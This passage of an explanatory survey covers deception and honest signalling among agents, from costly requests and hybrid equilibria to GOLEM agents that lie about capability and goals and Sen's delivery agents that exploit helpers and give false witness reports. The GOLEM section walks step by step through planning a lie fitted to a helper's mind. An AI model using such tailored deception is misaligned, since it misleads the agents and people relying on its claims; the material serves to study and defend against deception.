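A fine can replace the cost of asking. Suppose asking is free, but a third party later inspects half of all requesters and fines each healthy one 0.8. A healthy requester then expects to lose 0.4 by asking, which cancels its gain, and a needy one pays nothing. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, mention several other models in which only dishonest signals carry a cost. They also cite field studies that did not find the large costs the handicap principle predicts, although some studies did. Fines look like the better tool for agents whose needs someone can inspect later, but as with the postmen,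 an agent may leave without paying.

No cost or fine on the requester can make up for a helper's lack of a stake in the requester. If k is 0, then ka is also 0, and any loss is reason enough to keep the water. As Huttegger and Zollman (2013) put it in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, the helper gains nothing by reducing its own fitness. Even if the requester proves that it is dying of thirst, a self-interested helper with no stake in it will refuse. A small stake isn't always enough either. In the example, the helper refuses everyone if k is below about 0.44 and helps everyone if k is above about 0.67, so a request can affect its decision only between those values. For strangers, the prospect of later favours could supply the missing stake.

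### Whether honesty is worth its price

A costly request also uses up part of what the help is worth. Bergstrom and Lachmann compared honest requests with an arrangement in which nobody asks and the helper goes by the average requester. If m is the proportion of needy requesters, a helper that hears nothing does best to give the water to everyone when

d < k(ma + (1 − m)b)

and otherwise to nobody. In the example, it gives to everyone if more than two thirds of requesters are needy. The table shows average scores, including each agent's stake in the other, when asking costs 0.4, the least that keeps requests honest.

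| Proportion needy | Arrangement | Requester's score | Helper's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nobody asks, and the helper keeps the water | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 50% | Honest requests | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| 80% | Nobody asks, and the helper gives the water | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| 80% | Honest requests | 0.90 | 0.96 |

When 80% are needy, both agents would be better off if nobody asked. Honest requests save the helper from giving water to the healthy 20%, but this gains it only 0.02 on average, while its share of what requesters lose by asking is 0.16. When half are needy, the requester prefers honest requests, but the helper still prefers that nobody ask.

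The smallest cost that keeps requests honest, b − kd, doesn't depend on how many requesters are healthy. If only one in a thousand were healthy, the other 999 would still each have to give up 0.4 to distinguish themselves from it, although the helper would gain almost nothing from the distinction.

Neither agent can do better by changing its behavior alone. A helper that expects needy agents to ask will take silence as a sign of health, so a needy requester that stops asking goes without water. The helper would also lose water for no benefit if it gave to silent requesters while needy ones continued to ask, because the silent ones would be healthy.

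The same problem arises in Rufus Johnstone and Alan Grafen's version of the game, where need varies continuously and stronger signals do the sender more harm. Each agent's chance of surviving without the water is drawn evenly from 0 to 1. Bergstrom and Lachmann show that both agents do worse with honest signals than with guesswork unless k is above about 0.82. The difference can be small: for a parent and child, their formulas give the requester a payoff of 1.08 with signals and 1.11 without, and the helper 1.26 with signals and 1.28 without.

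A recent experiment seems to give stronger support for not asking. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had pairs of programs play 500 rounds of the game, learning from their rewards. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of three sets of payoffs. The requester's most common strategy was never to ask, which it learned in 83%, 46% and 82% of runs. The helper usually learned to keep the water under one set of payoffs and to give it under the other two, whether or not the requester asked. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game gives no incentive for honest signalling.

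Their experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. The requester was either thirsty or not thirsty throughout a run, so a request gave the helper no new information. Also, none of the three sets of payoffs satisfies kb ≤ d ≤ ka. With the first, the helper does best to refuse even a thirsty requester, and with the others it does best to help even one that isn't thirsty. The programs learned not to lose payoff by sending a useless signal. Their argument that asking never benefits the requester has a similar flaw, because it holds the helper's action fixed even though the purpose of asking is to change that action.

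### Requests that are partly honest

If asking harms the requester, but not enough to deter all false requests, requests can still carry some information. Huttegger and Zollman found a "hybrid equilibrium" in which every needy requester asks, some healthy ones ask too, and the helper grants only some requests. Zollman, Bergstrom and Huttegger later showed that several other signalling games with partly conflicting interests also have hybrid equilibria.

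Suppose that half of all requesters are needy and that asking costs 0.1 instead of 0.4. If the helper granted every request, every healthy requester would ask. The helper would then do better to refuse everyone, and nobody would have a reason to pay for asking. The two sides settle only when neither can gain by changing how often it asks or gives:

- A healthy requester gains b − kd = 0.4 from a successful request. It is indifferent between asking and staying silent if the helper grants a quarter of requests, since a quarter of 0.4 is exactly the cost.
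- The helper is indifferent between giving and keeping if two thirds of those who ask are needy. This happens when half of the healthy requesters ask.

Out of 100 requesters, 50 needy and 25 healthy would ask. The helper would give water to about 19 of the 75, of whom 12 or 13 would be needy. About three quarters of the needy would therefore go without despite telling the truth. On average the requester scores 0.79 and the helper 1.09, both between their scores for silence and for fully honest requests. Requests that take little or nothing from the requester thus waste less than those that take more. The helper protects itself from lies mostly by refusing requests.

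If askers lost even less by making a request, the helper would grant fewer requests, and almost none as that loss approached zero. The proportion of lies among requests would not increase, because it depends on when the helper is indifferent between granting and refusing them, which the loss from asking doesn't affect.

Kane and Zollman studied which of these arrangements a population would reach if successful strategies spread. They generated 1,000 random versions of the game in which costly, fully honest requests were an equilibrium and started each from 1,000 random mixtures of strategies. In almost half of the versions, very few starting mixtures led to honest requests. Huttegger and Zollman also report cases in which fewer than 20% of starting populations evolved to honest signalling, even though it was the game's only strict equilibrium, one in which any agent that changes its strategy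 does worse.

Kane and Zollman also gave requesters a choice between two signals, one costly enough to be fully honest and a lower-cost one that was not. In the vast majority of versions, the population was more likely to reach the partly honest equilibrium, using the lower-cost signal, than the fully honest one. The exceptions had very low costs for both signals.

These simulations left out chance and mutation. In *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025) added chance by simulating individual agents, and found that populations could still reach partly honest equilibria and stay there. Designers who control the rules can attach a large penalty to every request. Where agents learn for themselves what to say, a helper should probably expect a steady proportion of false requests.

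### Sharing when resources are hidden

In the Sidney game, only the requester has private information. When people share what they have, the helper may have it too, because it can pretend to have nothing to spare. This applies to need-based transfers, in which people who depend on one another pool their risks. Participants are expected to ask for help only when in need and to give to those who ask if they are able, but the rules don't require repayment.

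Claessens, Ayers and colleagues (2021), in *Need-based transfer systems are more vulnerable to cheating when resources are hidden*, designed an economic game to test how well people keep these rules when players' resources are visible or hidden. They ran three experiments in the United States, with 82 people recruited online, 80 students and another 42 people recruited online.

People broke both rules more often when resources were hidden. They were more likely to ask for help when they were not in need and to refuse a request when they had enough to grant it. Claessens and colleagues call these violations greediness and stinginess. The result held in all three samples, though they were small and not representative.

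A helper that can see a requester's supplies doesn't have to infer need from a costly signal, so requesters in need don't waste resources on signaling. Visible supplies also expose a helper that falsely claims to have too little to give, which a costly signal from the requester would not do. However, agents that work for competing companies may not want to show each other their stocks or workloads.

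Greediness and stinginess reinforce each other. If many requests are false, a person who refuses one is less likely to be turning away someone in need, and if many people refuse, someone in need may have to ask several times. The rules only require people to give if they can, so they don't correct this.

### Claiming to have no money

In *Hallmarks of Deception in Asset-Exchange Models*, Blom, Makarov and Godec (2024) studied a game in which the same lie can help a player gain money and avoid paying it. Players hold whole units of money and meet in random pairs. If both have money, a fair coin toss decides which player pays the other one unit. If only one has money, that player pays. If neither has any, nothing happens. The total amount of money never changes.

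Cheaters follow the same rules, except that they claim to have nothing in a proportion q of their meetings. When a cheater with money meets an honest player, the lie is always worth one unit. If the other player also has money, the cheater receives a unit instead of tossing a coin for it, which would gain nothing on average. If the other player is broke, the cheater keeps the unit it should have paid. Tax evasion is a comparable lie, and Blom and colleagues cite an estimate that it costs the United States about 100 billion dollars a year.

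Even occasional lies can have large effects. In a game with three players and ten units of money, one cheater lied in a fifth of its meetings. The most likely outcome was for the cheater to hold about eight units and each honest player about one.

In a larger society, a few cheaters prosper only if they lie often enough. Let z be the proportion of players who are broke. An honest player with money loses z units per meeting on average, because it must always pay a partner who has none. A cheater with money therefore gains q − z per meeting, which is positive only if it lies more often than other people are truly broke. If all players are honest and have m units on average, then

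z = √(m² + 1) − m

With an average of 10 units, z is about 0.05, so a handful of cheaters in a very large society would gain nothing lasting from lying in fewer than one in 20 meetings. If they lied in one in ten, they would keep accumulating money until a tenth of the honest players were broke. By then the honest players would have 4.95 units each on average, and the cheaters would own the rest, about half of society's money.

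Lying stops being an advantage when everyone does it. The average amount of money per player stays the same, since lying creates no money, but more players end up with none. With an average of 10 units, about 5% of players have no money in an honest society and about 7% in one where everyone lies half the time. If all players lied in every meeting, no money would move.

An observer can infer that some players are cheating from how unequal wealth has become. Blom and colleagues measure this inequality by the relative variance, which is the variance of the players' wealth divided by the square of its average, m. In an honest society it is √(1 + 1/m²), which is barely above 1 unless people are very poor. If half the players are cheaters who lie in one meeting out of 50, and average wealth is 50 units, the cheaters have about 81 units each on average and the honest players about 19. This gap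 raises the relative variance to about 1.76.

The observer needs only the number of players and the total amount of money to know what an honest society would look like. To measure the real society, it also needs everyone's true balance but not their names, so a bank could run the test on anonymous accounts without watching any meetings or detecting individual lies.

The test depends on knowing that nothing besides deception makes wealth unequal. In related models, unfair rules of exchange concentrate money among a few players without any deception, and an observer who wrongly assumed that the rules were fair would suspect cheaters. The test is also weak when everyone is dishonest. In the society where everyone lies half the time, the relative variance is only about 1.05, compared with 1.005 if everyone is honest, because lies that everyone tells equally often do not divide the players into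 rich and poor. Even when the test works, it shows only that there are cheaters, so a player who meets someone claiming to have nothing still doesn't know whether to believe the claim.

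## GOLEM: agents that deceive a helper by reasoning about its mind

Agents in GOLEM can fit a lie to the particular agent they want help from, whereas the false lists in the postmen problem and the false requests in the Sidney game would work equally well on any partner in the same position. *A Testbed for investigating personality-based multiagent cooperation* (Castelfranchi, de Rosis and colleagues, 1997) introduced GOLEM as a simulated world for studying how agents with different personalities work together. *Deceiving in GOLEM* (Castelfranchi, Falcone and de Rosis, 1998) then explored how an agent there can "pilfer" help by deceiving the helper.

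### Two towers and one base

*The Great Deceivers* (Dias, Aylett and colleagues, 2013) describes GOLEM as a blocks world, a setting from automated planning research where agents stack blocks. The agents want to build different structures from the same blocks, so one agent's success can make another's impossible. They differ in what they can do, and each may see parts of the world that others can't. An agent can build its structure alone or ask for help.

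The following example is based on GOLEM's published rules and is not a recorded run. Agent A wants to put the black block on the red block, and agent B wants to put the white block there, but the red block has room for only one. A gray block sits on the black block and a green block sits on the white one. Each agent needs two moves, one to uncover its block and one to place it on the red block. The agents take turns, B moves first, and a finished tower stays up.

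If each works alone, B uncovers the white block, A uncovers the black one, and B then finishes its tower, so A needs B's help to win. If B spends its first move taking the gray block off the black one, A can finish at once.

### Delegation and adoption

In Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, a requester delegates a task when it needs or would like another agent's action and includes that action in its own plan. A helper adopts the task when it takes on the goal because the requester has it, and keeps it only as long as the requester does.

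In what Falcone and Castelfranchi call weak delegation, A relies on something B is going to do anyway, without asking for it. If an unwanted block sat on the red one, A could leave it for B to remove, since B also needs the red block clear. A would only have to believe that B could and would remove the unwanted block in time, and prefer to leave the work to B.

In strict delegation, B knows that A is relying on it and agrees to do the task. The agents then share the beliefs that A wants the task done and prefers to have B do it, that B is able to do it, and that B has committed to doing it for A. None of these beliefs concerns why A wants the result or whether A could do the task alone, so A can deceive B even if everything in their agreement is true. In the example, A does want the gray block moved, and B can move it.

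A request can specify every step or only the result. Falcone and Castelfranchi see good reasons for leaving the details to the helper, which may know more about local conditions. A requester that lies about its purpose has a reason to be more specific, because a helper free to choose its own method may choose one that serves only the false purpose.

### Levels of help

A helper can also do less or more than the requester asked, or something different. The table applies Falcone and Castelfranchi's levels of help to the warehouse. Its two forms of sub-help also appear in Cantucci and Falcone's *Autonomous Critical Help provided by an Artificial Agent*. A has asked B to have its robot carry two crates to the loading dock, where A will load them onto a truck.

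| Level | What B does |
|---|---|
| Sub-help | Has its robot carry one crate |
| Critical sub-help | Sends one crate by conveyor belt |
| Literal help | Has its robot carry both crates |
| Over-help | Has its robot carry both crates and load them onto the truck |
| Critical help | Sends both crates by conveyor belt |
| Critical over-help | Sends both crates by conveyor belt and loads them onto the truck |
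| Hyper-critical help | Keeps the crates indoors because rain at the dock would ruin them |

To go beyond literal help, B has to work out why A wants the crates at the dock. Falcone and Castelfranchi regard this kind of initiative as what distinguishes a collaborator from a tool. They also warn that it can cause conflict even when both agents mean well, because B may spoil a plan it only partly knows or do something its role doesn't permit. So a helper that departs from a request may still be acting in good faith.

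Cantucci and Falcone tested critical help in an experiment with 26 people. A humanoid robot asked each person which period of art they liked, then chose a virtual museum tour based on the answer and the curators' priorities. It gave 15 people a different tour from the one they had asked for. On average, they rated their satisfaction with the choice 3 out of 5, and four of them gave it the lowest score. Several of those who got the period they had asked for gave it a 5. With so few people the result is only suggestive, but it fits the warning that a helper's initiative can go wrong.

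The level of help also affects which lies work. Suppose there is a yellow block on the table that neither A nor B needs, and A asks B to uncover the black block, claiming that it wants to put a block on the yellow one. A literal helper will uncover the black block. A critical helper might instead put some loose block on the yellow one and leave the gray block where it is, which would satisfy A's stated goal but ruin its real plan. A would do better to say that it wants the black block specifically on the yellow one, since B then has to uncover the black block to help.

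Critical helpers are not always harder to deceive. They think about the requester's purpose, so they are more likely to notice when a request doesn't fit it. But they also act on more beliefs about the requester, and a lie about any of these can misdirect their help.

### Choosing a lie to suit the helper's personality

*Personality Traits and Social Attitudes in Multiagent Cooperation* (Castelfranchi, de Rosis and colleagues, 1998) treats an agent's personality as a combination of traits and attitudes. In GOLEM, these influence when an agent asks for help and how it responds to requests. One agent might ask for help whenever somebody else can do the job, while another might ask only when it can't do the job itself. A third might do exactly what it is asked and no more.

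A GOLEM agent may help because it has a helpful personality, without expecting anything in return. Such an agent isn't self-interested in the sense used for the warehouse agents. A requester can deceive it without falsely promising repayment, but needs to know what its willingness to help depends on. The table gives some possible rules for the helper, B, and the false beliefs that would lead B to help the requester, A.

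| B's rule | What A would need B to believe |
|---|---|
| Help anyone who asks | Nothing false |
| Help only agents that can't do the task themselves | A can't lift gray blocks |
| Help only if its own tower doesn't suffer | A doesn't want to build on the red block |
| Help only agents that help others | A is a helpful agent |
| Never help | No belief would be enough |

Dias and colleagues say GOLEM agents can lie about their capabilities, goals and personality, which correspond to the middle three rows. A lie that works on one helper may be useless with another. If B helps anyone who asks, A gains nothing by pretending to be weak. If B cares only about its own tower, A can admit that it could lift the gray block.

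Outside GOLEM, too, the best lie depends on why the helper helps. *Facial Deception in Humans and ECAs* (Poggi, Niewiadomski and Pelachaud, 2008), a study of deception by people and animated characters, distinguishes several reasons for adopting someone else's goal. For example, one person lends another a car in exchange for the use of a flat, someone dives into the sea to save a stranger, and a driver lets a pedestrian cross because the light is red. A false promise might work on the car's owner, and a false cry for help on the swimmer. The driver would be more likely to respond to a false signal that the pedestrian has the right of way.

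### The forms deception can take

As Falcone and Firozabadi report, Castelfranchi and colleagues classified deception in GOLEM by several distinctions:

- **About an agent or about the physical world.** A can misstate its own abilities, or describe blocks that B can't see. Because agents see different parts of the world, any falsehood about the world is possible.
- **Intended or accidental.** GOLEM agents make plans, and a plan can include getting another agent to believe something. But they don't know all the effects of their actions, so they may also mislead each other by accident.
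- **Active or passive.** In passive deception, A lets B remain ignorant of something crucial or go on believing something false.
- **With or without communication.** A can send B a message, or it can hide a block and say nothing.
- **By bluff or by lie.** A bluff communicates through behavior, as when A strains at the gray block and gives up while B is watching. The corresponding lie would be "I can't lift gray blocks".

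The definition of deception used so far requires intent, so it excludes accidental deception. The broader classification is still useful to a helper, because a false belief caused by accident can do as much harm as one caused on purpose. If A truthfully says that it is building near the yellow block, B may wrongly conclude that A doesn't need the red one. B loses its tower whether or not A meant to mislead it, although A is less to blame if it didn't.

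One deception can belong to several categories. When A strains at the gray block, for example, it intentionally and actively deceives B about an agent, by bluffing. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents, uses the term "capability deception" for an agent's misrepresentation of what it can do. The term covers pretending to be more capable as well as less capable, but only if the claim serves the agent's goal or leads the other agent to act on a false belief.

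### One deception step by step

According to Falcone and Firozabadi's report, deception in GOLEM always serves some other goal and arises from a conflict. Agents may have conflicting goals for the blocks, as when A and B both want to build on the red one, or conflicting social goals. Even if their towers needed different blocks, A might want B to lift for it while B wanted to help only agents that couldn't lift for themselves.

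Poggi and colleagues explain how wanting help can lead to deception. If A wants B to do something, and believing X would cause B to do it, then A has a reason to want B to believe X, whether or not X is true. A has no need to lie if the truth is enough to persuade B.

To use this reasoning, A needs what Falcone and Firozabadi call an image of B's mind, covering matters such as B's capabilities, personality, goals and plans. Suppose A believes, correctly, that B can lift gray blocks, wants the white block on the red one, and follows two of the rules in the table together. B helps only if the requester can't do the task itself and B's own tower won't suffer. The illustration then runs as follows:

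1. A works out that B will finish first unless B spends its next move uncovering the black block.
2. A predicts how B would respond to an honest request. B would refuse, because A can lift the gray block itself and would use the black one to stop B's tower.
3. A looks for beliefs that would change B's answer. B would have to believe that A can't lift gray blocks and that A wants the black block on the yellow one.
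4. A considers whether B knows anything that would contradict these claims. A has lifted gray blocks only in a part of the world that B can't see, and it hasn't yet done anything that would reveal its real goal.
5. A makes both claims and asks B to take the gray block off the black one.
6. B infers that A can't manage alone and that the red block will remain free. Helping seems to cost B only one move, so it adopts the task and takes the gray block off.
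7. A puts the black block on the red one. B can no longer build its tower.

This looked to B like a cooperation possibility, because giving up one move would let A build something A couldn't build alone. But the agents could complete only one tower between them, with or without the lie, and the lie changed which agent's tower got built.

A told the truth about the action it wanted from B and lied only about its reasons for asking and its need for help. According to Poggi and colleagues, even self-serving speakers can't always deceive, partly because nobody would know what they wanted if they never told the truth. B would learn nothing useful by checking that A really wanted the gray block moved.

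The plan also depends on A being right about B. If B helped only agents with a record of helping others, A's claims about its strength and its goal would be irrelevant to B's decision. If B had once seen A lift a gray block, the attempt could fail and also give B reason to doubt A's other claims.

### What a suspicious helper could check

Several of Castelfranchi and Falcone's ingredients of trust also apply to a requester's claims, so they can help B decide what to examine.

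B could test A's competence by asking it to try lifting the gray block. If A lifts it, B knows that A's claim to be unable to was false, but if A fails, B learns little, because A can fail on purpose. B would get better evidence by watching A when A has no reason to pretend, or by asking agents that have seen A work.

A might not depend on B even if A can't lift gray blocks. Another agent might be free to help, or A might be able to reach its stated goal without the black block. To judge this, B has to know something about A's alternatives as well as A's strength.

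B can't see whether A is willing to put the black block on the yellow one, or whether A will still be willing once the black block is free. B can protect itself anyway by offering to move the gray block after finishing its own tower. If A's story is true, A loses only a little time, but if A wants the red block, the offer is worthless to A because B will already have put the white block on it.

The offer to help later removes what A would gain from the lie, as all-or-nothing deals do in the postmen problem. The offer fails when help is useful only if it comes immediately, so A has a reason to claim it is in a hurry. B could check that claim too, although some emergencies leave no time to do so.

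The theory of delegation is less useful to B here. Falcone and Castelfranchi discuss how the requester can verify that the helper has done its task. The requester can check for itself, ask a third agent, leave the check to the helper or do without one. B instead needs to check what A does with the help. They had little reason to provide such a check, because they studied conflicts that arise when a helper tries to help too well and set aside those that arise from the helper's own goals.

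Once A finishes its tower, B can see that the black block isn't where A said it would go. This is evidence that A lied about its goal, although A might have changed its mind. B has still seen nothing to suggest that A can lift gray blocks. If B merely stops believing what A says about its goals, A can keep pretending to be weak.

### What the testbed leaves open

GOLEM is a formal, exploratory testbed that shows how an agent could plan a deception, but it does not measure how often such deceptions succeed or are detected. The illustration does not measure this either, because A wins after being given an accurate image of B, and B was given no reason for suspicion. An agent that had to infer B's personality from a few encounters would presumably make mistakes, and GOLEM gives no basis for estimating how many.

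Dias and colleagues point out that GOLEM agents also can't lie about requests they have made or plan to make. For instance, A couldn't falsely tell B that it had already asked agent C. Dias and colleagues say such lies would require second-order reasoning (reasoning about how other agents reason), which GOLEM lacks.

It isn't entirely clear where this limit falls. When A lies about its goal, it seems to need some idea of what B thinks A wants, which is already a belief about B's view of A's mind. GOLEM agents might form this belief from a simple profile of each agent's abilities, goals and personality. Such a profile would let A predict that B will help a weak agent with a harmless goal, but not that B will wonder why A is telling it so much about itself.

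In a later paper by some of the same researchers, *Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?* (De Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues, 2003), agents' mental states are probabilistic, so a deceiver can try to make a belief less certain without reversing it.

Helpers received less attention than deceivers. Falcone and Firozabadi observed that participants in the 1998 workshop mostly treated deception as "a sort of game topic", while the sessions on trust drew wide interest. In a later paper, Castelfranchi listed questions to be dealt with, including how agents could suspect, discover and defend themselves against cheaters. A helper like B, which has just seen its tower become impossible, would need an answer to at least one of these questions before A's next request.

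## Package-delivery agents that take help, return none and lie about others

The deceived helper in GOLEM relied on its beliefs about the requester's goals and abilities. The delivery agents that Sen studied in 2002 ignore both and decide whether to grant a request largely from their records of the help they have given and received. A requester names the package it wants delivered, so the helper can work out how much work the favour would add for itself and save the requester, but it can't tell whether the requester will ever return the favour.

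In these experiments, exploiters accept help but never help anyone. They make no promises, but they benefit because reciprocative agents (reciprocators) help strangers who might help them later. Exploiters follow a fixed rule, so any intention to mislead is their designer's. They make false statements only as witnesses, when a helper asks them about another agent.

### The cost of carrying another agent's package

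All packages start at a depot with four straight roads leading out of it. Destinations are one, two or three units away, and agents can't cross from one road to another. Each agent carries one package at a time and returns to the depot for the next, so it travels twice the distance to the destination for each delivery. There are 100 agents with 500 packages each. An agent working alone would need about 2,000 time units to deliver its 500 packages.

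An agent at the depot can ask another agent there to take its package along. Let d1 be the distance the helper is already going and d2 the distance to the extra package's destination on the same road. The helper's extra cost is

- d2, if d2 ≤ d1
- d2 + (d2 − d1), if d2 > d1

Carrying the extra package costs the helper one unit per unit of distance. If the helper has to go past its own destination, the longer return adds to this cost. For example, if it is going 2 units out and takes a package for an address 3 units out, its extra cost is 3 + 1 = 4, while the requester saves 6.

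The helper's extra cost is always less than the 2 × d2 that the requester saves, so every such favour is a cooperation possibility. If all combinations of distances are equally common, the extra cost averages about 2.4 units and the saving averages 4.

### Deciding by the balance of past favours

A reciprocator's balance with another agent is the work that agent's help has saved it, minus the extra work it has done to help that agent. Because favours save more than they cost, two agents that do each other one favour of the same size both end up with a positive balance. The chance that a reciprocator grants a request is

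1 / (1 + exp((c − βm − balance) / τ))

Here c is the extra cost of the favour, m is the average cost of the helper's deliveries, and exp(x) means e to the power x. The designer chooses β and τ. A stranger, whose balance is 0, has an even chance of getting a favour that costs βm. A smaller τ makes the chance drop more sharply around that cost.

Suppose c and m are both 4, β is 2 and τ is 0.75. For a stranger, the exponent is (4 − 8) / 0.75 = −5.33, and the chance of help is 0.995. If the helper has already spent 6 units on the requester and received nothing, its balance is −6, the exponent is 2.67 and the chance is 0.065. At a balance of −4, the chance is exactly 0.5.

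The cautious reciprocators in Sen's experiments have a β of 0.5. They would grant a stranger the same favour with probability 0.065, and a favour that costs one unit with probability 0.79. They therefore tend to begin with small favours and grant larger ones as their balance improves.

The element of chance lets cooperation start, because if every agent waited to receive help before giving any, nobody would make the first move. Sen gave this reason in 1996, when he introduced the model. He decided against tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying a partner's last move, because it ignores the size of a favour. An agent that spent five minutes collecting someone's photographs could ask for a two-hour round trip to the airport in return, and a tit-for-tat partner would agree. In his experiments, tit-for-tat agents did slightly less work on average than reciprocators, but they shared it much less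 evenly.

Sen also noticed that a balance records only favours, so a refusal doesn't change it. If an exploiter has turned down ten requests from a reciprocator but has not yet asked it for anything, the reciprocator still treats it as a stranger. Sen suggested subtracting something for each refusal. The subtraction would have to be small, since an agent may refuse because it is busy.

### Caution and generosity

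Sen first had reciprocators rely only on their own balances. With β at 0.5, they finished their deliveries sooner than exploiters until exploiters made up about 80% of the group. At about 90%, reciprocators did more work than if they had ignored everyone else. With β at 2, exploiters finished sooner in every mixture he tried. But in groups with only 10% exploiters, both kinds of agent did better with the higher β, because the more generous reciprocators formed partnerships more readily.

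A rough calculation in Sen's 1996 paper helps explain these results. It estimates how much an exploiter can take from each reciprocator before its requests start to fail, by adding up the chance of help over all the amounts of work that helping could require. With the settings above, this limit is about 2 units of work if β is 0.5 and about 8 if β is 2. In an evenly split group of 100, an exploiter could therefore gain roughly 100 units from 50 cautious reciprocators, or 400 from 50 generous ones.

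A reciprocator can go on trading favours for as long as it has packages. Over T deliveries, it gains about

pT(r − c) / 2

where p is the chance of an interaction at the depot, r is what a favour saves and c is what it costs. With 500 deliveries and the average costs given earlier, this is about 390 × p. By this estimate, generous reciprocators would do worse than exploiters even if p were 1, while cautious ones would do better if p were above about a quarter.

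The estimate leaves out what reciprocators lose by helping exploiters, so it can't explain why even cautious reciprocators do worse once exploiters are a large majority. But it does show why the number of deliveries matters. The gain from reciprocity can keep growing as the experiment goes on, while an exploiter can gain only a limited amount from each reciprocator.

### Asking everyone

An exploiter that has used up one reciprocator's goodwill can move on to another that knows nothing about it. To prevent this, Sen introduced believing reciprocators, which ask all the other agents for their balances with the requester. A believing reciprocator adds these to its own balance and uses the total in the formula. Work that one reciprocator does for an exploiter then counts against the exploiter with every believing reciprocator.

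This worked well as long as exploiters reported their balances truthfully. Even with β at 2, exploiters gained little, and they did not gain noticeably more when they made up more of the group. Reciprocators finished much sooner than when each relied on its own experience, but they did worse as exploiters became more common because they had fewer potential partners.

However, a believing reciprocator has no way to check what a witness tells it. Sen therefore tested two kinds of lying exploiter. An exploiter never does any work for others, so its true balance with another agent is positive if that agent has helped it and 0 otherwise. When a helper asks for this balance:

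- An individual liar reports −C × balance if the balance is positive, and otherwise tells the truth.
- A collaborative liar reports −C × balance if the balance is positive, and otherwise reports P.

In the experiments, C was 1 and P was 10. Suppose a reciprocator once delivered a package 3 units out for an exploiter. The exploiter's true balance with that reciprocator is +6, but either kind of liar would report −6. Liars therefore give worse reports about reciprocators that have helped them more.

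Each collaborative liar praises every agent that hasn't helped it. At first this includes the reciprocators, but the liar stops praising a reciprocator as soon as it receives a favour from it. Other exploiters never help anyone, so the liar keeps praising them. Collaborative liars can therefore praise each other without planning together or knowing who the other exploiters are.

### What the lies did

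Individual liars made little difference while they were a minority. Once they made up more than about half the group, their negative reports outweighed the positive ones that reciprocators gave about each other. Reciprocators then stopped helping one another and did all their own work, while the liars still got a little help. This kind of lying mainly spoils cooperation for others. Sen says that exploiters may not gain much by it and that he included them to study disruption, so a self-interested agent would need some further reason to lie.

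Collaborative lying, however, could greatly benefit the liars. When more than 20% of agents were collaborative liars, they overwhelmed the believing reciprocators. False praise could make up for any number of unreturned favours, so reciprocators kept helping exploiters that had never helped them. The reciprocators did about 3,500 time units of work, about 75% more than the 2,000 needed to deliver only their own packages. When liars made up about 60% of the group, they could cut their own work roughly in half. Above 70% they began to do worse because they had fewer reciprocators to exploit.

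The exact thresholds are less certain than the overall pattern. In a version of the study that Sen published with two colleagues in 2000, the believing strategy failed when individual liars made up about 35% of the group, or collaborative liars about 25%. After a colleague redesigned the program and reran the experiments for the 2002 paper, the thresholds were 50% for individual liars and 20% for collaborative liars.

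### Believing only those who have helped

To protect reciprocators from these lies, Sen had them count a witness's report only if their own balance with that witness is positive. He calls this strategy learned trust. An exploiter never helps anyone, so no reciprocator ever has a positive balance with it, and its reports never count. Ignoring all witnesses would also protect reciprocators from the lies, but it would again let exploiters go from one reciprocator to the next.

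In the following example, an exploiter asks a reciprocator it has never dealt with for a favour that would cost 4 units. Two honest witnesses have both helped the reciprocator in the past. Each has spent 3 units on the exploiter and reports −3. A collaborative liar reports +10. The other settings are the same as before.

| What the reciprocator counts | Balance it uses | Chance of help |
|---|---|---|
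| Only its own experience | 0 | 0.995 |
| The two honest reports and the false one | +4 | 0.99998 |
| Only reports from agents that have helped it | −6 | 0.065 |

The single false report outweighs both honest ones because the liar can claim any balance, while the honest witnesses report only what they actually lost. Agents that learn whom to trust discard the false report and keep the honest witnesses' warning.

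In Sen's experiments, reciprocators that used learned trust limited exploiters' gains in every mixture of agents. Whether the exploiters lied individually or collaboratively made no difference, as one would expect if no agent counts their reports. The table below shows the average time agents took to finish their deliveries when half were reciprocators with learned trust and half were collaborative liars.

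| τ | Reciprocators | Exploiters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1,616 | 1,969 |
| 0.75 | 1,630 | 1,944 |
| 4 | 1,677 | 1,858 |

With τ at 0.75, exploiters saved less than 3% of the 2,000 units they would have needed working alone, and reciprocators saved about 18%. Exploiters did better when τ was 4 because a bad balance then counts for less. At a balance of −6, the chance of getting the favour in the example would be 0.38 instead of 0.065.

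### Few deliveries, large groups and over-generous first help

Reciprocators have to find partners before they can trust any witnesses. Until then, exploiters can take advantage of one reciprocator after another, which is why they finished slightly ahead when each agent had only a few deliveries. Reciprocators with learned trust did better once each agent had more than about 100 deliveries, while those that relied only on their own balances needed about 500 under similar conditions.

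Sen adds that reciprocators needed even fewer deliveries to come out ahead if exploiters didn't lie. It isn't clear why, since under learned trust an exploiter's report doesn't count whether it is true or false.

Group size matters for a similar reason. With 500 deliveries each and equal numbers of reciprocators and exploiters, reciprocators did better as the group grew from 50 to 200 agents, because they had more potential partners. Beyond 200, they gradually did worse, and in a group of 500 the exploiters overtook them. Each exploiter could take a little from each of 250 reciprocators, and 500 deliveries weren't enough for the reciprocators to make up the loss. Sen expected more deliveries to move this point to larger groups, and he recommended a lower β for large groups.

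Learned trust doesn't protect reciprocators whose first favours are too generous. In a group of 100, exploiters did better once β was above about 15. When m is 4 and β is 15, a reciprocator with a total balance of −56 still has an even chance of granting another 4-unit favour. An agent that tolerates losses this large gains little from collecting bad reports.

No strategy of this kind helps if agents meet only once or a few times. Sen accepts that exploiting others is then the logical choice. This is a serious limitation in open systems.

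### When helpful agents lie

Agents using learned trust assume that helpful agents are also honest. Sen acknowledges that this may be false. A helpful agent might speak badly of its partner to others so that the partner has more time to help it. He suggests that agents could learn separately how helpful and how honest others are. Later trust models do this by comparing a witness's reports with other evidence.

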